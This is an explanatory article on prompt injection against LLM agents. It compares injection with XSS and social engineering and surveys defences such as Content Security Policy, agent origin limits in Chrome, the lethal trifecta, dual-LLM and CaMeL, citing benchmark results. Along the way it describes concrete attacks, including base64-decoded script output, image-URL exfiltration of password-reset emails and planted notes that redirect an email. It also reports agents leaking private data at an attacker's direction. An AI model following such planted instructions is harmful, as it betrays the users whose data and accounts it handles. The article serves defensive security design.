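If injection isn't a parsing mistake, security engineers need another way to think about it. David C proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making the program check whose authority a request carries. David C argues that they can't repair a language model this way, so they should assume that attackers will sometimes mislead it, and they should limit the resulting harm. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

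Johann Rehberger, who compared prompt injection with XSS in 2023, offers another analogy in social engineering, the security term for tricking a person into doing something, such as paying a false invoice. CERT.at tells a story that fits both analogies. A chief executive received a phishing email and forwarded it to a secretary, writing "please handle this". The chief executive wanted the secretary to check whether the email was genuine, but the secretary did what it demanded.

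Social engineering is the better guide to what many attacks look like. They are plausible requests in plain language, which a search for suspicious characters or phrases will miss. The analogy also explains why training a model helps but never gives full protection, as with staff who learn to spot phishing. It has limits, because an employee might grow suspicious after a few strange emails, whereas an attacker can often test a model thousands of times with no memory carried over between attempts. Some effective attacks are also strings of tokens that make no sense to people, as Hines and colleagues note, and would be unlikely to fool a person.

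The deputy model is more useful to a system designer because it draws attention to the language model's privileges. A designer can list what Marvin can read, send and delete without predicting how a stranger will phrase an email. The word "inherently" is harder to justify. It fits the results of Nasr and colleagues better than it fits Fable 5.1's two failures in 2,800 attempts, and later models may make it look too strong. A designer who accepts it too readily loses some convenience by withholding access that a model could have handled safely, but rejecting it too early may give a stranger free access to someone's mailbox.

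## Which web defences still help?

Websites limit XSS in two ways. Escaping and sanitizing clean the input so that a stranger's text doesn't run as code. Other measures limit the harm a malicious script can do if one gets through. For example, a site can hide its login cookie from scripts, or send a Content Security Policy that restricts where its pages can load resources from. Cleaning works only if the developer knows how the text will be interpreted, which is possible with a parser but not with a language model. Limiting the harm doesn't require that knowledge, so those measures are much more useful for agents, though they usually need some redesign.

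### XSS in a model's output

Escaping still has one important use, which is to stop a browser from running code in a chatbot's answer. The answer usually appears in a web page, where the browser treats a script tag in it like any other. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a case involving the chatbot DeepSeek. A prompt gave the model a base64 string and told it to output only the decoded text, which was HTML containing JavaScript. The chat page inserted the answer without escaping it, so the script ran and could read the user's login token and cookies.

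This is ordinary reflected XSS, except that the payload passes through a model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian attribute the flaw to the page, and output encoding fixes it just as it did in the forum. If the application saves the answer, for instance in a support ticket, and later shows it to someone else, the attack becomes stored XSS. A filter on user input could easily miss the DeepSeek attack, because the dangerous characters appear only after the model decodes them. Developers therefore have to treat a model's output as untrusted, even when they wrote the model's instructions themselves.

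### Images, links and Content Security Policy

Chat pages rarely escape everything, because people want links and images in their answers. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) explains how an attacker can use an image to steal data. Planted instructions tell an assistant to search the mailbox for password resets, encode the results, and display an image whose address is on the attacker's server and ends with the encoded text. When the browser requests the image, it sends the data to the attacker without the user clicking on anything. Cookie theft through XSS sends data out in a similar way, but this attack needs no script.

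A Content Security Policy (CSP) can block this. The site sends a line such as this one with each page:

`Content-Security-Policy: img-src 'self' https://images.example.com`

The browser then loads images only from the site itself and from images.example.com. Even if the model follows the attacker's instructions completely, the browser never sends the request. It checks the image's address against a list, so rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker.

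An allowed domain can still leak data. Suppose images.example.com lets anyone open an account and see which addresses visitors have requested, or runs a service that fetches any address included in a request. An attacker could use either feature to collect the data. Willison therefore wants the allowlist limited to sites that won't expose the data, even through their logs.

A Content Security Policy doesn't stop people from following ordinary links. An attacker can have the assistant show a link labelled "fun monkey pictures", with the stolen data in its address, and wait for a click. The application can check links against its own list of approved addresses, but a persuasive answer might still get someone to paste an encoded string into the attacker's website. An agent that can send email or fill in forms doesn't need an image to leak data. In the Comet demonstration, the agent posted the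 password in a Reddit comment.

### Why the same-origin policy doesn't contain an agent

The same-origin policy restricts a script according to the origin of the page it runs in, but an agent has no origin of its own. It can read a bank statement, keep the text in its context window, open Reddit and type the text there. The browser treats this like a person copying text from one site to another, which the policy does not prevent.

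Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often agents leak data this way. They built imitation pages for ten kinds of private site, such as banks and pharmacies, and for five places where data could end up, such as Reddit and Google Forms. Each agent first did a task involving private information on one page. It then did a harmless task on another, where the attacker had planted instructions to write that information into the page. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted in 99 of 150 runs. A real attacker would probably succeed less often, because in this test the agent had always just handled the data the attacker wanted.

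Leaks also happened without an attacker. Wang and colleagues put a page with private data in a frame on another site's page and asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser, to write a summary of the whole page in a text box. The browser copied the private data into the outer page every time.

Their remedy, SOPGuard, labels each piece of the agent's data with the site it came from and applies the same label to anything the model writes using that data. If the agent is about to enter labelled data on a different site, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. This reduced the leaks on their benchmark to zero and added 2% to 6% to the running time.

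### Origin limits in Chrome

Google tries to keep irrelevant sites away from the agent in the first place. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design called Agent Origin Sets:

1. The user gives the agent a task, and the model that plans its steps proposes the origins it needs.
2. A gating function, which never sees web content, decides which of these are relevant to the task.
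3. Each relevant origin goes on either a read-only list or a read-writable list.
4. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including adverts from other origins on a permitted page.
5. The agent can click and type only on read-writable origins.
6. Before the agent opens a new origin, a separate model checks whether it is relevant. Ordinary code also limits addresses that the planning model has written to known public ones, since an invented address could contain private data.

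This should stop an attack like the one on Comet, because summarizing a Reddit thread gives the agent no reason to open Gmail. It helps less when the task involves both the mailbox and a site where the attacker can read what the agent posts. The relevance check also relies partly on a model's judgement, although an attacker can't feed text to that model directly. Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable list. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a banking site or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to ask before the agent buys something or sends a message. Parker gives no figures for how often attacks still succeed.

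*ceLLMate* (2025) describes a design closer to CSP. A website's developers list what each kind of request to the site does, and software blocks any request from the agent that the policy for the user's task doesn't allow.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a restored same-origin policy would be both too weak and too strict for agents. It would be too weak because an attack can stay within one site, for instance when a planted review gets the agent to post the customer's account details in a public comment on the same shop. It would be too strict because people want agents to move data between sites, such as laptop specifications from several shops into a note-taking app. In the paper's tests, 53% to 73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model driving the agent. The tests were deliberately harsh, because the attacker could choose a model's output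 once the model had read untrusted text.

### The lethal trifecta and the privilege-drop rule

Origins matter less outside the browser, where an agent may have access to a mailbox, a calendar and a folder of files. In June 2025 Willison named the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, find something worth stealing and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. A designer can check for the combination without guessing how an attacker will word the instructions, but has to account for every way data can leave, including through image requests. The trifecta covers only theft, and an agent that can't send anything out may still delete someone's email.

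A broader rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the least trusted author of the text it reads. The same-origin policy instead ties a script's privileges to the page it runs in, which is why a script in a stranger's comment could run with the forum's privileges.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a similar principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They propose six designs that achieve this to different degrees:

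- **Action selector:** the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- **Plan-then-execute:** the model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which the system then combines with the others.
- **Dual LLM:** one model plans and another reads.
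- **Code-then-execute:** the planning model writes a complete program, which ordinary software runs.
- **Context minimization:** the system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer, so that a malicious prompt can't shape the answer.

None of these designs produces a general-purpose agent that can do anything its user asks. With map-reduce, a recruiter's software could have a fresh model score each CV separately. A line hidden in one CV could still raise that CV's score, but it couldn't lower the others.

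### Two models and a controller

Willison proposed the dual-LLM design in April 2023. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model calls the tool that fetches it, and the controller stores the email as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`, which the privileged model tells the controller to display. The privileged model never reads the email, so any instructions a stranger put in it don't reach a model that could act on them. The quarantined model can pass an answer directly to the privileged model only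 if the controller can check it, for example against a fixed set of categories.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding a flaw in this design. Suppose the user says, "Send Bob the budget. His address is in the meeting notes." The quarantined model has to find the address, and a line planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The attacker has changed only the value of `$VAR2`, so the privileged model follows its original plan and sends the budget there without seeing the address.

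DeepMind's system, CaMeL, addresses this by tracking where each value came from. The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
notes = read_notes()
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment=find_file("budget"))
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It tags each value with its source and who may read it. A value calculated from another inherits that value's tags. `address` came from `notes`, so it counts as untrusted if the notes do. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, such as "send email only to trusted recipients". If the address isn't on the user's trusted list, the system can ask the user to approve it.

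CaMeL is the closest equivalent to a prepared statement for language models. The program is written before any untrusted text arrives, so that text can supply values but can't add code. Unlike a database, CaMeL still needs a model to interpret the text, so it also needs rules about which values can be used where. Someone has to write those rules, and users who get too many requests for approval may start approving all of them.

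### What CaMeL costs

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's original score as 67% of tasks completed on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much lower score, with CaMeL completing only 29 of the 97 tasks that contained no attack, while SecureClaw, a rival system, completed 59. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded in that test. SecureClaw's developers adapted CaMeL for the comparison themselves, so the results may understate its performance.

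CaMeL reduces task success less with newer models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also extended AgentDojo to teams of agents. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, with most of the improvement coming from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the test used a fixed list of attacks, so it doesn't show that the model would resist an attacker who adapts. In each of the few attacks that got past CaMeL, one agent put a stranger's text into a message to another agent, which treated the whole message as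 its user's instructions. After the researchers gave the agents a separate channel for untrusted data, no attack succeeded.

These experiments ran CaMeL without its data policies, so they tested whether an attacker could change the plan, but not whether an attacker could get the budget sent to the wrong address. The policy checks protect against that, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes in AgentDojo's banking section.

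Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tracking. In a simplified example, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" if the account balance is low. CaMeL tags the variable as private only when the change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays "rich" and untagged, so anyone who sees it learns that the balance is high. Programmers can repair this kind of flaw. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose tracking rules come with computer-checked proofs, which nobody can offer for a model's resistance to persuasion.

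CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that tasks with CaMeL took an average of 165 seconds with one of the models tested and 105 seconds with the other, at least ten times as long as without a defence.

Planning ahead is hardest when an agent has to look at a screen to know what to do next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote long programs with branches for whatever might appear. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that didn't have to plan ahead. An attacker could also exploit the branches. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice, the agent may click on an advert that looks like one.

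SPIDES, a system by Zverev and colleagues, lets the agent adjust its plan as it goes. It hides untrusted text on a page behind placeholders. If the agent asks to see the text, SPIDES applies the privilege-drop rule by requiring the user's approval for anything the agent does from then on at a site where the user might have an account. With five recent models, SPIDES blocked every attack and completed between 67% and 86% of tasks, with about two approvals per completed task. It depends on websites labelling which parts of their pages strangers wrote. Those labels are part of the page, so an attacker who finds an XSS flaw in the site can change them.

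### Applying the rule to an email assistant

A stranger who emails Marvin's owner can put text in front of them but can't do anything else in the mailbox. Under the privilege-drop rule, a model that has read the stranger's email has the same limit. It can summarize the email or draft a reply for the owner to check, but the software won't let it search for "password reset", forward the results or delete the evidence, however the stranger words the request.

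Some useful requests conflict with the rule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an owner who asks the assistant to use recent emails to reply with whatever information the sender wants. This task needs private data, a stranger's text and an outgoing message at once. A fixed plan prevents the stranger from adding a recipient, but here the stranger is the intended recipient. The planted text can make the assistant search more widely and hide what it finds in the reply as invisible characters, so an owner who reads the draft carefully could still approve it.

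The quarantined model can't call tools, but the stranger can still influence even its plain summary. The summary might leave out a deadline, or describe a fraudulent invoice as already approved by the owner. Tallam and Miller point out that it could also repeat a hidden instruction to forward a file, which the owner might then carry out. CaMeL's checks on tool calls don't help, because the assistant has only displayed the text its owner asked for. Escaping doesn't stop people from posting lies on a forum either, but the problem is milder there because readers can see who posted them. A summary appears as the assistant's own words, so the application should at least show the sender's name beside it and link to the original email.
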